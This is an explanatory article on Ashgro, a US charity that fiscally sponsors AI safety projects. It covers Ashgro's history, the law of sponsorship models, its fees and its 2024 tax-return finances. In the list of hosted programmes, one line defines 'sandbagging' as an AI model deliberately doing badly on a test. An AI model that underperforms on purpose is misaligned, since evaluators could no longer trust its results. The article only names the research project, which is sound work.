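# Ashgro: fiscal sponsorship and operations support for AI safety projects

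## What Ashgro is and how it began

Ashgro Inc. is a US charity that takes AI safety projects into its own legal entity and handles their money, contracts and payroll. AI safety is research and related work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Project leaders provide the ideas and do the work itself.

Researchers need such a service when a funder agrees to give them a grant but the rules allow it to pay only a charity. The researcher may be an individual or part of a small group with no charity of its own.

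Ashgro's *FAQs* list private foundations and donor-advised funds as the usual funders of this kind. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction, and later recommends which other charities should get the money. Both kinds of funder often insist on paying a public charity, which in US law is a charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code and has broad public support. A project can set up its own public charity, but Ashgro calls that "complex, expensive and time-consuming", and it is often not worth doing for small or temporary work.

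Fiscal sponsorship is the common way around the problem. An existing charity agrees to receive and manage money for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The sponsor is the legal entity that the funder pays. Convergence Analysis, another AI safety nonprofit that hosts a few outside teams, calls this entity the "receiving charity" in its post *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. According to the post, the receiving charity holds the funds, provides contracts, files the tax returns and makes sure the money goes to a charitable purpose.

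Ashgro generally offers comprehensive (Model A) fiscal sponsorship, in which the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its lead becomes an Ashgro employee. It takes projects from most countries, as long as they work on AI safety and are funded mainly by grants or donations. The FAQs give two examples of a good fit: an independent technical researcher who has received a grant, and the head of a new five-person organisation doing policy research.

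### AI Safety Support

Ashgro's chief executive, JJ Hepburn (Jason Hepburn in the tax filings), came to this work through an earlier organisation, AI Safety Support, which he and Linda Linsefors founded in 2020. Its web page went up in May, and it became an incorporated association in Australia in October. Linsefors announced it in November on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

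It set out to help people who were starting a career in AI safety or moving into it from another field. The founders offered calls to anyone who wanted advice. They ran online discussion days twice a month, at times that suited different parts of the world, and were starting a mentorship scheme. The field was so new that third-year PhD students could be mentors. The organization later added a newsletter, free health coaching and fiscal sponsorship for other people's projects.

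The founders had themselves needed another charity to receive donations during AI Safety Support's first year. In an appeal for donations, AI Safety Support reported two pledges, one from Canada and one from the United States, that depended on the gifts being tax-deductible. The launch announcement directed such donors to Rethink Charity, a separate organisation that could accept deductible gifts from both countries, and payments from US donor-advised funds, on AI Safety Support's behalf. The same announcement mentioned that a fairly large donation had been delayed by "an unknown amount of time", which made other gifts more urgent.

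Institutional money did arrive. According to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, the group had received $425,000 from three funders by July 2022:

- $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations, largely for the donor Jaan Tallinn
- $200,000 from the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX
- $25,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, through its Long-Term Future Fund

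### The MATS grants

AI Safety Support received much larger sums for MATS (originally Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars), a training programme that provides talks, workshops and a mentor for people new to alignment research. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In its early rounds, the programme belonged to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, not to AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended the funding. It works closely with the foundation Good Ventures.

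Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* lists three grants totaling $1,538,000, awarded in November 2022 for the third cohort. Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants, totaling $1,240,840, for the fourth cohort, and later dated that support to June 2023. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* lists a further $428,942 for the fourth cohort, given to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative rather than AI Safety Support.

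An award of $732,631 for the winter 2023–24 programme followed in November 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)*. The largest award, in May 2024, was a pair of grants totalling $2,381,609, listed as Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* describes an October 2024 award of $709,567 to let up to ten mentors and scholars continue their research. The five awards total about $6.6 million over just under two years.

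Like MATS, the Astra Fellowship was an outside programme with money at Ashgro. It pairs independent researchers with experienced advisers for two or three months. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship* covers $617,000 for participants.

The grant databases list the recipient only as "AI Safety Support". Although Hepburn also runs Ashgro, the legal entity that took the money was almost certainly the Australian charity, AI Safety Support Ltd. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, a database entry that draws on the Australian charity register, puts the charity's revenue at $154,000 in 2021, $3.0 million in 2022 and $5.7 million in 2023, presumably in Australian dollars. In 2023 the charity had the equivalent of 2.3 full-time staff and spent $5.6 million, as one would expect of an organisation passing money on to other people's projects. Ashgro had only $75,000 of contributions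 in 2022, and it did not list MATS among the programmes it reported for 2023 and 2024.

MATS has since received money under its own name. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $2,321,550 to an organisation called MATS Research for research during the winter 2024–25 cohort.

### The pause of July 2023

On 30 July 2023 Hepburn announced on the EA Forum that AI Safety Support was on "an indefinite pause". It had been inactive for a while, and he wanted to make that official. He called it a pause because the organisation might reopen one day, possibly under someone else. He wrote that lack of funding was only part of the reason, and that he was not looking for offers of money.

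The Australian charity stayed open. Hepburn wrote that it would continue to support several other projects and that none of them should be affected. The grant record supports this, as three of the five MATS awards, worth about $3.8 million, date from after the announcement.

AI Safety Support's own work stopped, and Hepburn explained how in the comments that followed. The organisation had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and ran out of money while waiting for a decision, and he was also burnt out. A few days after the announcement, he learned that the fund had delayed its decision because it was short of money too. He took this as a sign that the application had been good enough to keep under consideration, since the fund would already have rejected one below its normal bar.

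Hepburn had lost another possible source of funding because of the Long-Term Future Fund's silence. A few weeks earlier, he had been talking to a private donor who could have paid for a year of AI Safety Support. The donor hesitated mainly because the fund had still not decided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money, so took the delay to mean that it had concerns about the organisation. Had Hepburn known that the fund was short of money, he could have told the donor, and he thought that would have helped with the fund's shortage too.

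This is Hepburn's account, which is specific but doesn't include the donor's or the fund's version. Although his organisation had run out of money, he asked mainly for better communication, which he thought would help however long decisions took. He also said that if he ran a fund, he would hold fixed application rounds, set a decision date so easy to meet that it would be "embarrassingly achievable", and publish at the end how much applicants had asked for and how much they got.

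AI Safety Support's own programmes ran out of money at about the time its legal entity was handling more than ever. The MATS grants were probably restricted funds, which a charity may spend only on the purpose for which the donor gave them, so AI Safety Support could not have used them for its own coaching or newsletter.

### A separate American charity

Ashgro already existed before the July 2023 pause. Its tax return lists 2022 as the year of formation, according to Siviq, a website that republishes data from Form 990, the yearly public return of a US charity. Holdings' *Ashgro Inc* dates Ashgro's tax-exemption ruling to January 2023, about six months before Hepburn's announcement.

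Ashgro is a Delaware nonprofit corporation with a postal address in Wilmington. The IRS classes it as a public charity under section 509(a)(1), which generally requires at least a third of a charity's support to count as public. Gifts from a single private donor count only up to 2% of total support, while gifts from other public charities generally count in full. On its 2024 return, Ashgro reported total support of $6,394,635 since its formation, of which $5,755,183, or 90%, counted as public. That is well above the one-third threshold, although Ashgro was still in its first five years, when a new charity does not yet have to pass the test.

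As of 15 January 2025, Cause IQ, a database of US nonprofits, listed Ashgro's California registration as delinquent, with the status "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". California uses that status for charities with missing filings or fees, and it does not affect the federal tax exemption. Cause IQ gives no reason for the delinquency, and Ashgro may well have resolved it since.

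Ashgro Inc. and AI Safety Support Ltd are therefore two charities, registered in two countries. They are easy to confuse, partly because Hepburn is behind both. An older mission statement in Ashgro's filings promises support for "anyone who wants to contribute" to AI safety, with a focus on new and aspiring researchers, which is almost exactly AI Safety Support's purpose. In 2023 Ashgro also ran a programme under the initials AISS. It subsidised health treatment for AI safety researchers from a practitioner who knew the field, and ended when its money ran out. On the giving site Every.org, a donation page titled *AI Safety Support* describes the group as "hosted at Ashgro Inc". This suggests that Ashgro hosted some of AI Safety Support's activities in the United States for a time, while the Australian charity carried on separately. On its 2024 return, Ashgro reported that it had no related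 organisations.

The two ventures also differ in how they are funded. AI Safety Support's own work depended on grants that its founders had to apply for. Ashgro's operations team is funded mainly by a percentage of the grants and donations that its projects bring in, though it also accepts donations. The fee may be a response to the earlier failure, since Hepburn wrote that "a core part" of his decision to close was not wanting to be an applicant again. But this is an inference, because he does not mention Ashgro in that comment, and it is complicated by the fact that Ashgro had its tax exemption months before the pause. The fee spreads the risk over many applications, most of which other people write, but if a project's grant is late, Ashgro's share is late too.

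### Board and staff

The 2024 return lists three directors. Hepburn is the full-time president and chief executive, with reported compensation of $44,675 that year. Anastasiia Gaidashenko is secretary and Hunter Jay is a board member; both are unpaid and work about an hour a week. Two of the three directors count as independent. The board amended the bylaws to fix its size at three. Rachel Williams was chief operating officer in 2023 and was paid $42,307, but is not among the officers on the 2024 return.

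The operations team is small. In a job advertisement from 2025 or later, Ashgro sought an operations associate to work remotely, possibly part-time, under a manager named only as Richard, who reports to Hepburn. The associate would start with basic tasks, such as sending template emails, uploading a monthly invoice and transferring money to prize winners, and would keep doing some of them for the foreseeable future because there were so few people to do them.

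## How a project operates inside Ashgro

In comprehensive sponsorship, a project becomes part of Ashgro. This arrangement is also called Model A, a name that comes from the American lawyer Gregory Colvin. His *Fiscal Sponsorship* (1993) describes six lawful ways for a charity to sponsor a project and orders them by how much financial independence the project keeps, with Model A leaving it the least.

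### Models A and C

Under Model A, the people running the project become employees or volunteers of the sponsor, and the sponsor pays the project's bills directly. The sponsor also owns the money the project raises, the equipment it buys and any copyrights from its work. Promises a project lead makes to a funder may bind the sponsor too, since the lead is acting on the sponsor's behalf.

The main alternative is the pre-approved grant, or Model C. The project stays a separate entity, such as a company, an informal group or one self-employed person. It applies to the sponsor for a grant, the sponsor's board approves the work as serving the charity's purposes, and the two sign a grant agreement. Fundraising starts only after they sign. The sponsor receives the money as its own income and grants it to the project. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors (NNFS), an association of US sponsors,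 considers Model A particularly useful for projects with employees. According to NNFS's *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*, Model C is most common in the arts.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the money? | The sponsor, until it spends it | The sponsor until it makes the grant, then the project, on the terms of the grant agreement |
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The project |
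| Who is liable? | The sponsor | The project, although the sponsor must choose and monitor it with care |
| Who has the last word? | The sponsor, on both the work and the spending | The project on how it runs itself, the sponsor on whether to release money |

Under Model A, sponsors typically delegate daily decisions to a project director or an advisory committee, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026), a summary of a lawyers' conference held that October. Ashgro likewise offers to take on the accounting, legal and tax compliance "so you are free to conduct the project". But the director acts as the sponsor's agent, so the sponsor can overrule the director.

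### Why the sponsor must keep control

US tax rules make it awkward for the usual funders of this work to pay a researcher directly. Donor-advised funds cannot make grants to individuals (Council on Foundations, *Taxable Distributions for Donor-Advised Funds*). They can pay an organisation that is not a charity, but only if the charity holding the fund exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means vetting the recipient, signing a written agreement and collecting reports on how it spends the money.

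Private foundations have more freedom to make grants to individuals for study, travel and similar purposes, but they owe a tax on such grants unless they meet the conditions in the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. A foundation must choose recipients objectively and follow a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. To get that approval, it must show that the procedure is likely to produce the work it pays for and that it will supervise the grants. A foundation that funds only a few researchers may well find it easier to pay a public charity.

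Donors cannot avoid these rules by having a charity pass the money along. If a donor gives a charity money earmarked for someone else, Colvin explains, the IRS treats the gift as going straight to that person. The donor loses the tax deduction, a foundation faces the rules it was trying to avoid, and the charity may lose its exemption.

A sponsor avoids this by keeping "control and discretion" over the funds, a phrase from the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968). That ruling allowed a charity to give money to organisations that were not tax-exempt. The charity had limited the payments to specific projects that furthered its own purposes, and it kept records of the spending. The same test still applies, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026), written by congressional staff.

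This is why Colvin disliked the older term "fiscal agent", which implies that the sponsor takes instructions when it has to give them. *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship?* (2012), from Colvin's law firm, Adler & Colvin, adds that projects tend to value a sponsor for its back office, but gifts are deductible because the sponsor has charitable purposes of its own and the project serves them. Ashgro's requirement that projects work on AI safety therefore has a legal use as well as a practical one.

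Model A passes the test fairly easily, because the money stays inside the charity until the charity spends it. Colvin considered it the form least exposed to an IRS challenge. Model C needs more care. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* warns that if the outside project raises money for itself, the sponsor becomes a mere conduit.

State law generally requires a charity that raises money for a particular purpose to spend it on that purpose, even though the IRS wants the charity to have discretion over the money. Colvin's solution was a restricted fund, in which the sponsor commits the money to the project but keeps the right to find other people to carry it out if the original team does not perform. The restriction therefore protects the project's purpose better than it protects the project's founder. Colvin worked this out for Model C, but the reasoning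 seems to apply at least as well to Model A, where the sponsor employs the team.

### One grant from inquiry to closure

Ashgro's FAQs and its job advertisement for an operations associate show how it handles several stages of a grant. For the other stages, the general practice of Model A sponsors is the best guide.

A project lead first sends an inquiry, and answering these is one of the tasks that Ashgro lists in the advertisement. Next comes a sponsorship agreement. Funders may have their own requirements for it. The Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information*, for example, asks for three items:

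- verification that the project furthers the sponsor's charitable purposes
- a statement that the sponsor keeps complete discretion over the money
- terms for ending the arrangement

The Bush Foundation signs its grant agreement with the sponsor and lists the sponsor as the grantee on its website. This is normal under Model A, so searching grant databases for a project's name can miss its funding.

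The funder then pays Ashgro, which takes its fee. As of July 2025, Ashgro typically charged 5% to 10% of a project's total revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and how complex its purposes were. For comparison, Social Good Fund's *Sponsorship Admin Cost* gives a standard rate of 8% for Model A projects, plus $29 a month.

Calling this a "fee" is slightly misleading, because Ashgro already owns the grant and is moving money from a restricted fund to its general fund. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the transfer does not count as income in the sponsor's accounts. It pays the sponsor for taking on the project's legal risks as well as for bookkeeping. A sponsor may charge extra for costs that one project causes, such as additional insurance or a lawsuit.

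Suppose a funder gives $150,000 for a project with one US employee on a salary of $100,000. The employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65% of that salary.

| | At a 10% fee | At a 5% fee |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Ashgro's fee | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| Salary | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer payroll tax | $7,650 | $7,650 |
| Left for everything else | $27,350 | $34,850 |

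"Everything else" would include health insurance, travel, software and computing time. The top and bottom of the fee range differ by $7,500, more than a quarter of what remains at the higher rate. A self-employed researcher would owe both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll tax, so that tax is not really a cost of sponsorship. The researcher also pays income tax on the salary, because Ashgro's exemption doesn't cover the people who work for it.

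Once the money arrives, the lead can check the project's balance in Ashgro's online portal instead of emailing back and forth. Ashgro hires the lead and any other staff. Its operations team advises them on what spending the rules allow and reviews their expenses for compliance.

Ashgro also handles part of the reporting. Under Model A, the sponsor files one annual Form 990 covering all its projects, so individual projects don't file their own. The sponsor is also accountable to the funder because it signed the grant agreement, although the project lead is usually the one who knows what the research found.

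Ashgro's FAQs do not cover what happens when a project closes or leaves. The project might move to another sponsor or to a new charity set up by the lead, and any restricted money would normally have to stay with the same charitable purpose. If the work ends, the funder's grant agreement may determine what happens to the remaining money. Colvin warned that Model A sponsors ran into legal trouble at this stage if the two sides had not agreed on separation terms at the start.

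### Payments that cause trouble

Paying a US salary with money from a US foundation is the easy case. The tasks listed in Ashgro's advertisement are all examples of past work, and several involve harder cases.

Ashgro accepts projects from most countries, but employing staff outside the United States is difficult because it generally means following local payroll and employment rules. Charities often hire through a local company or engage people as contractors instead, where the law allows it. Ashgro does not specify in its FAQs which methods it uses, but Plex, the coordinator of the website AI Safety Info, credits it with "helping us figure out how to pay a global team" in a testimonial on Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*. For a worker abroad, whatever the local system charges would replace the 7.65% in the example.

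Sending prize money is among the most basic tasks in the advertisement, but working out the tax on it is among the most advanced. Ashgro had staff "figure out how to handle tax withholding for prize payments" and explain it to the project concerned. The United States generally requires a payer to withhold 30% of US-source prize money that goes to a non-resident, unless a treaty or exemption applies. A research competition with entrants from ten countries could therefore need different tax treatment for each winner.

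Ashgro also invoices the UK government. This suggests that at least one project had British public money, which not every sponsor will handle. The Peace Development Fund's *Fiscal Sponsorship Program* rules out government grants, and Social Good Fund may charge up to 20% for them. Ashgro's FAQs do not list a separate rate for government grants, though its fee depends partly on complexity.

One task in the advertisement was to find out why deposits from some grants were not arriving and to get them paid. It also involved working with the project's staff on "the cash flow problem resulting from the grant conditions". The advertisement does not name the grants or explain the conditions.

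In the worked grant, one month of the $100,000 salary costs about $8,970 with payroll tax. If the first payment came three months late, Ashgro would need about $26,900 to keep paying the employee. It could not properly take this from another project's restricted fund, so it would have to use the charity's general money. Ashgro's fee on the grant would be at most $15,000 and would also arrive late. A sponsor with thin margins can cover a few such gaps at once but not many, so the project may have to delay hiring.

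### Lobbying and elections

Hosted projects also share Ashgro's political limits. As a 501(c)(3) charity, Ashgro may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate. It says it could not, for example, support a campaign to elect a member of Congress who intends to push for AI safety measures, however well the cause fitted its mission.

A public charity may do some lobbying, but Ashgro has to limit it, and it counts a paper supporting proposed AI safety legislation as this kind of work. Non-partisan research and policy analysis are acceptable. So a policy group at Ashgro can study a bill freely but has to be careful about urging legislators to pass it.

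All the projects inside a Model A sponsor share one lobbying allowance, since legally they are one charity. The Peace Development Fund makes its projects track lobbying every quarter for this reason. Ashgro presumably has to keep a similar count, and one project that lobbies heavily could leave less of the allowance for the others. The Nonprofit Law Blog notes that if one project intervened in an election, the sponsor would risk its own tax exemption. Every other project depends on that exemption to receive grants.

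### What a project lead gives up

The main objection to Model A is that a project's founder hands legal control to the sponsor, then relies on the sponsor to stay solvent and act quickly. Ashgro could in principle refuse an expense, replace the lead or close the project.

A written agreement is the first safeguard, but under Model A it is not obvious who the other party is, because the project is part of the sponsor and the lead is on its payroll. Usually a steering committee, often an informal association of the project's founders, signs on the project's behalf. Social Impact Commons' *'Model A' Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement*, a template that any sponsor can use, takes this approach. Ashgro's FAQs do not mention such a committee or specify what rights a lead would have in a dispute.

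Who owns the work is also worth settling in the same document. Superbloom, another fiscal sponsor, owns the intellectual property its projects create unless a written agreement provides otherwise, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026). For an AI safety project, this could include code, datasets and a website people know by name. Ashgro's FAQs do not address who owns intellectual property.

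Ashgro's solvency is harder to secure by contract. Ashgro may not spend a project's restricted money on anything else, but the restriction cannot recover money that Ashgro has already spent. Projects also share legal risk, because someone with a claim against one project would ordinarily sue Ashgro, which holds the money for all of them. Insurance reduces this risk. The corporate form also helps protect the leads' personal assets, which is an advantage over working without a legal entity.

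The portal shows a lead the project's balance on Ashgro's books, but not whether Ashgro has enough cash to cover every project's balance at once. Outsiders have even less information, because Form 990 does not require Ashgro to report each sponsored project's finances separately.

That may change, because the US Treasury announced in April 2026 that it would revise the form to collect more information about who runs sponsored projects and who controls their money. The bill, H.R. 9721, would also require sponsors to report each project's funding, activities, start date and responsible officer, and would tax a charity 20% of any amount it passed on as an improper conduit. A House committee approved the bill 23 to 15, according to Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Smucker Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act Advances Through Ways and Means Committee* (2026).

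The reporting rules would probably apply to Ashgro, since Nonprofit Law Blog's *HR 9721* (2026) reads the bill's definition as covering Model A. The same post calls project-by-project disclosure unnecessary and "enormously costly". The cost could be noticeable for a sponsor with a handful of operations staff, although Ashgro already has to track each project's balance for its portal. As of late October 2026, the bill and the new form were still proposals, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

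Code for Science & Society, another fiscal sponsor, commits in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* to answering inquiries within one business day and finding a path to a solution within three. Ashgro's FAQs contain no comparable commitment. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, calls the Ashgro team "very responsive" on Ashgro's home page, though a home page is likely to feature satisfied clients. The job advertisement gives a more mixed picture, since it calls for someone who writes quickly and can prioritise, but also for consistent handling of cases where "there are gaps in the process".

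A prospective lead can check some of this before signing. The City of San Francisco's *Choosing a fiscal sponsor* suggests asking for a sample agreement, looking for past legal or financial problems, and finding out what current and former projects think. At Ashgro, a search for past problems would turn up the delinquent California registration, and former projects could describe what leaving was like.

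## The projects Ashgro hosts and what its accounts show

Ashgro's latest public tax return covers 2024 and names 18 programmes, on which Ashgro spent $2.32 million that year. No 2025 return was on file in September 2026. It may not appear for some time, since the IRS received the 2024 return on 13 January 2026, about two months after the usual extended deadline.

### The 2024 programmes

Three projects accounted for 59% of the programme spending, according to Siviq's copy of the return:

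- Apart Research ($520,593) runs hackathons, short research sprints and fellowships, some of which have led to academic papers.
- Timaeus ($500,354) studies how AI systems develop during training, using a mathematical framework called singular learning theory. Its researchers work mainly from Berkeley, London and Melbourne.
- Orthogonal ($339,757) works on the theory of how to align AI systems as they become more capable.

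Even a large Ashgro project can be a small operation. In 2023, according to Holdings, Orthogonal ran a fellowship with three fellows and three mentors, held a retreat for eight people, and published 11 technical posts and 10 strategy posts.

The other fifteen programmes spent $960,441 between them, an average of about $64,000. Ashgro gave only their names on the 2024 return, so this grouping is partly guesswork:

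| Kind of work | Programmes |
|---|---|
| Research | ALTER, Decode Research, Human Agency Benchmarks, Neural Interactive Proofs, Ontology Identification Project, Sandbagging |
| Training and support for people in the field | AED, Affine, Cape Town, Catalyze Impact, Equiano, Kairos |
| Public education | Robert Miles YouTube, Stampy |
| Funding | Fund for AI Safety |

In the project names, "sandbagging" means an AI model deliberately doing badly on a test. Stampy is the team behind the website AI Safety Info, and Catalyze Impact helps people start new AI safety organisations.

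Ashgro had listed nine programmes for 2023. Eight of them continued into 2024, and only AISS, the subsidised health scheme, dropped off.

The count of eighteen is probably too low. Holdings' grant data for 2024 show $57,367 for AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together in research teams, and $7,810 for Cadenza Labs, a group that studies the inner workings of AI models. Neither is on Ashgro's list for that year. The money may have arrived too late to spend, or Ashgro may have left them out, since it wrote that the smaller programmes "include" those it named, which suggests the list may be partial. CORAL, which works on the mathematical theory of rational agents, and Medronho appear only in records from 2025 or later.

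It is harder to tell which projects Ashgro still hosts, because its home page and FAQs do not list current ones. Timaeus has since moved to its own charity, but its director's testimonial is still on the home page. For most of the others, the 2024 list is good evidence that Ashgro hosted them that year but weak evidence that it still does.

In an update on the funding website Manifund, Apart Research described Seldon, a company that Apart's founder, Esben Kran, was building, as a "for-profit sister organization". Apart said it would itself stick to public-interest research and training. Nonprofit Law Blog's summary of the 2026 tax meeting includes the rule that charitable money may not subsidise an affiliate's non-charitable work. As long as Ashgro hosts Apart, it has to make sure that none of Apart's grants pay for Seldon.

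### Two unclear cases

ALTER (the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience) is an Israeli nonprofit with its own legal entity, yet Ashgro listed it as a programme in both 2023 and 2024. Ashgro is unlikely to have received American grants and passed them on to Israel in 2024. Its return for that year reports only $29,960 in foreign grants, and the amounts match grants that it attributed to Timaeus and Apart. Its other spending in the Middle East and North Africa, the region that includes Israel, was $718.

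So ALTER's work at Ashgro in 2024 was either very small or done mostly by people living elsewhere. Ashgro probably hosts some of ALTER's activities, while ALTER itself remains an independent Israeli organisation.

The Fund for AI Safety is part of Ashgro but has no obvious project team. According to its donation page on Every.org, *The Fund For AI Safety*, it will support research and "innovative projects", and part of each gift will go to operating costs. Kran is among the donors shown. Ashgro listed the fund as a programme in 2023 and 2024, but the page still read "Coming Soon" in June 2026.

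The fund can't have given much to outside organisations in 2024. Ashgro's grants that year totalled $70,280, and Timaeus and Apart accounted for $59,960 of that. The remaining $10,320 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for researchers who had finished MATS, and nothing connects that grant to the fund. The fund could have supported other Ashgro projects without the money appearing in the grant total, because a transfer between two projects in the same charity is not a grant. Donors to the fund might reasonably ask who chooses the recipients, since Ashgro would have an interest in keeping the money with projects it already hosts.

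### Income and reserves

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75,000 | $2,104,518 | $4,240,415 |
| Expenses | about $14,000 | $527,410 | $2,672,983 |
| Net assets at year end | about $61,000 | $1,637,653 | $3,205,085 |

Nearly all the 2024 revenue, $4,187,186, was contributions. Ashgro reported no government grants, so the invoices to the UK government it mentions in its job advertisement must be from another year or be included in the $25,299 it reported as programme service fees.

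Ashgro's 2024 surplus of $1.57 million and its margin, which Siviq ranks above that of 84% of similar nonprofits, are misleading as measures of profit because Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor. A charity generally records a grant as income once the funder has committed to it without conditions, even if the project will spend the money over the next two years. At the end of 2024, $2,908,662 of Ashgro's net assets was restricted, presumably because funders had given it for particular projects that had yet to spend it.

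That left $296,423 for everything else. Ashgro's management costs were $351,838 in 2024, so the unrestricted money would have covered them for about ten months with no new income. In practice, fees would keep coming in, but the reserve also has to cover late grants, disputes and uninsured legal claims. Ashgro reported only $2,406 of insurance costs for the whole charity, which seems low for one legal entity carrying the risks of 18 programmes, although it may have recorded some insurance under another heading.

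Ashgro held $3.19 million in cash and savings at the end of 2024, more than its total restricted funds. At least on that date, it had enough money to cover the balances that project leads see in the portal.

Ashgro's management costs were 8.3% of revenue and 13.2% of expenses. The first figure falls within Ashgro's 5% to 10% fee range, but it does not measure the average fee. Management costs are what Ashgro spends on running the charity, whatever the source of the money. A large grant in December, for example, would lower the percentage of revenue without changing anyone's fee.

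The figure also depends on how Ashgro divides people's time. It put $39,622 of Hepburn's $44,675 compensation under programmes, so the programme figures probably include some of the cost of running the sponsor.

Unrestricted net assets grew by about $178,000 during 2024 from the audited 2023 figure. If restricted money paid for all the programme work, Ashgro needed roughly $530,000 of other money to cover management and add that much to its reserve. A 10% fee on every contribution would have produced $419,000, and interest and other income came to $53,000, which leaves at least $58,000 unexplained. Donors may have given this money to Ashgro itself, or they may have given it for a project without formally restricting it. In the second case, part of the $296,423 reserve is already committed to that project, and the reserve would last less than ten months.

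### Staff abroad

Ashgro reported five US employees in 2024, up from three in 2023. It reported 61 people abroad: 34 in Europe, 17 in East Asia and the Pacific, and ten elsewhere. (Adding up every row gives 112, because Ashgro repeated the counts for the two largest regions on separate lines for grants.)

Siviq labels these 61 people "employees", but the IRS asks charities to count employees, agents and independent contractors together in that column. The spending suggests they are a mixture. Ashgro spent $1.01 million on programme work in Europe, about $30,000 per person, and $61,169 in East Asia and the Pacific, about $3,600 per person. A sum of $3,600 can hardly be a year's full-time pay, so many of these people must have worked part-time or for short periods. Ashgro also paid $920,577 for contract services across the whole charity, more than the $834,548 it paid in salaries to non-officers.

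Ashgro reported that nobody received more than $100,000, so five US employees could account for at most $500,000 of those salaries. The other $335,000 or so presumably went to staff in other countries.

Ashgro may well hire people outside the United States through Remote Technology Services, the only contractor it paid more than $100,000. It paid Remote $106,350 for "software solutions", but Remote is best known for employing people in other countries on behalf of its clients. If Ashgro uses it for that, a project lead abroad might legally work for Remote's local company or as a freelancer, even though Ashgro says in its FAQs that it hires project leads as employees. This affects tax, sick pay and job security, so a lead abroad may want to ask which arrangement would apply.

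### The audit

Ashgro has had its accounts audited for 2023 and 2024. On its original 2023 return, it reported all $1,637,653 of its net assets as unrestricted. After the first audit, it reclassified $1,519,374 of that as restricted, leaving $118,278 unrestricted.

In a note on the 2024 return, Ashgro called the reallocation "immaterial" and said it did not need to amend the earlier return. The reallocation left total net assets unchanged but moved 93% of them from one category to the other, and that split is one of the most important figures in a fiscal sponsor's accounts. A funder relying on the original return would have thought Ashgro had $1.6 million to fall back on, about fourteen times the true amount.

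The mistake also persists in databases. Ashgro kept the old split in the prior-year column of its 2024 return, so Siviq shows unrestricted net assets falling by $1.34 million that year, when they actually rose. There is no sign that Ashgro misspent anything, and audits are meant to correct such errors. But the mistake does suggest that Ashgro's bookkeeping had not kept up with its work in its first full year of hosting projects.

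### What outsiders can check

The two testimonials Ashgro chose for its home page do not discuss its fee, any dispute or what it was like to leave. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus could now describe leaving, and his account would be more useful to a prospective project than the praise.

Funders' own returns don't show which Ashgro projects most of the money was for. Holdings lists $2.55 million of grants to Ashgro in 2024, but only $129,187 of that, or 5%, came from grants whose stated purpose names a project. The largest grant, $1,176,285 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, is listed as "General Nonprofit Support".

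Charity ratings add little. Charity Navigator's page on Ashgro, *Sangro Inc*, has the right mission and tax number but the wrong name. It gives Ashgro full marks on six of seven accountability checks, including financial statements and an audit committee. Ashgro fails the seventh because it does not publish its tax return on its website, though it directs readers to copies on Guidestar in its FAQs. The checks rest largely on what Ashgro reported about itself, which can be very wrong, as in the original 2023 return.

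### The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act

H.R. 9721, which Rep. Lloyd Smucker introduced on 16 July 2026, would fill some of these gaps by requiring sponsors to report on each project separately, including the date any arrangement ended. For Ashgro, that could split the $960,441 into fifteen figures and show which projects had left. It would not show each project's fee or unspent balance.

By Nonprofit Law Blog's reading, the bill covers Model A sponsorship where the sponsor publicly solicits money for a specific project. It might therefore not cover a researcher at Ashgro who lives on one grant arranged without a public appeal. Sponsors would leave out the names of individuals who are parties to an arrangement, but the budget and description of a one-person project could still make it easy to work out who the person is and roughly what they earn.

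The case for disclosure relies on the example of Alliance for Global Justice, a charity that sponsored Samidoun. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the US Treasury designated Samidoun in October 2024 as a sham charity raising money for a terrorist organisation, but the sponsor never had to name it on its Form 990. According to Ripon Advance's *Smucker-led Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act heads to full House* (2026), Smucker accepts that "the vast majority" of sponsors act responsibly but argues that taxpayers who subsidise charitable gifts are entitled to know how charities use them.

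Most of the specific objections concern definitions and penalties. Independent Sector (2026), a membership body for US nonprofits and foundations, complained that the bill does not explain what counts as "discretion and control" over a project's money, who would judge it, or whether a charity could appeal. It also objected that the bill sets no minimum project size, which would matter at Ashgro, where many projects are small. The Council on Foundations (2026) warned that the bill's definition would exclude some arrangements that people now call fiscal sponsorship and include others that they don't.

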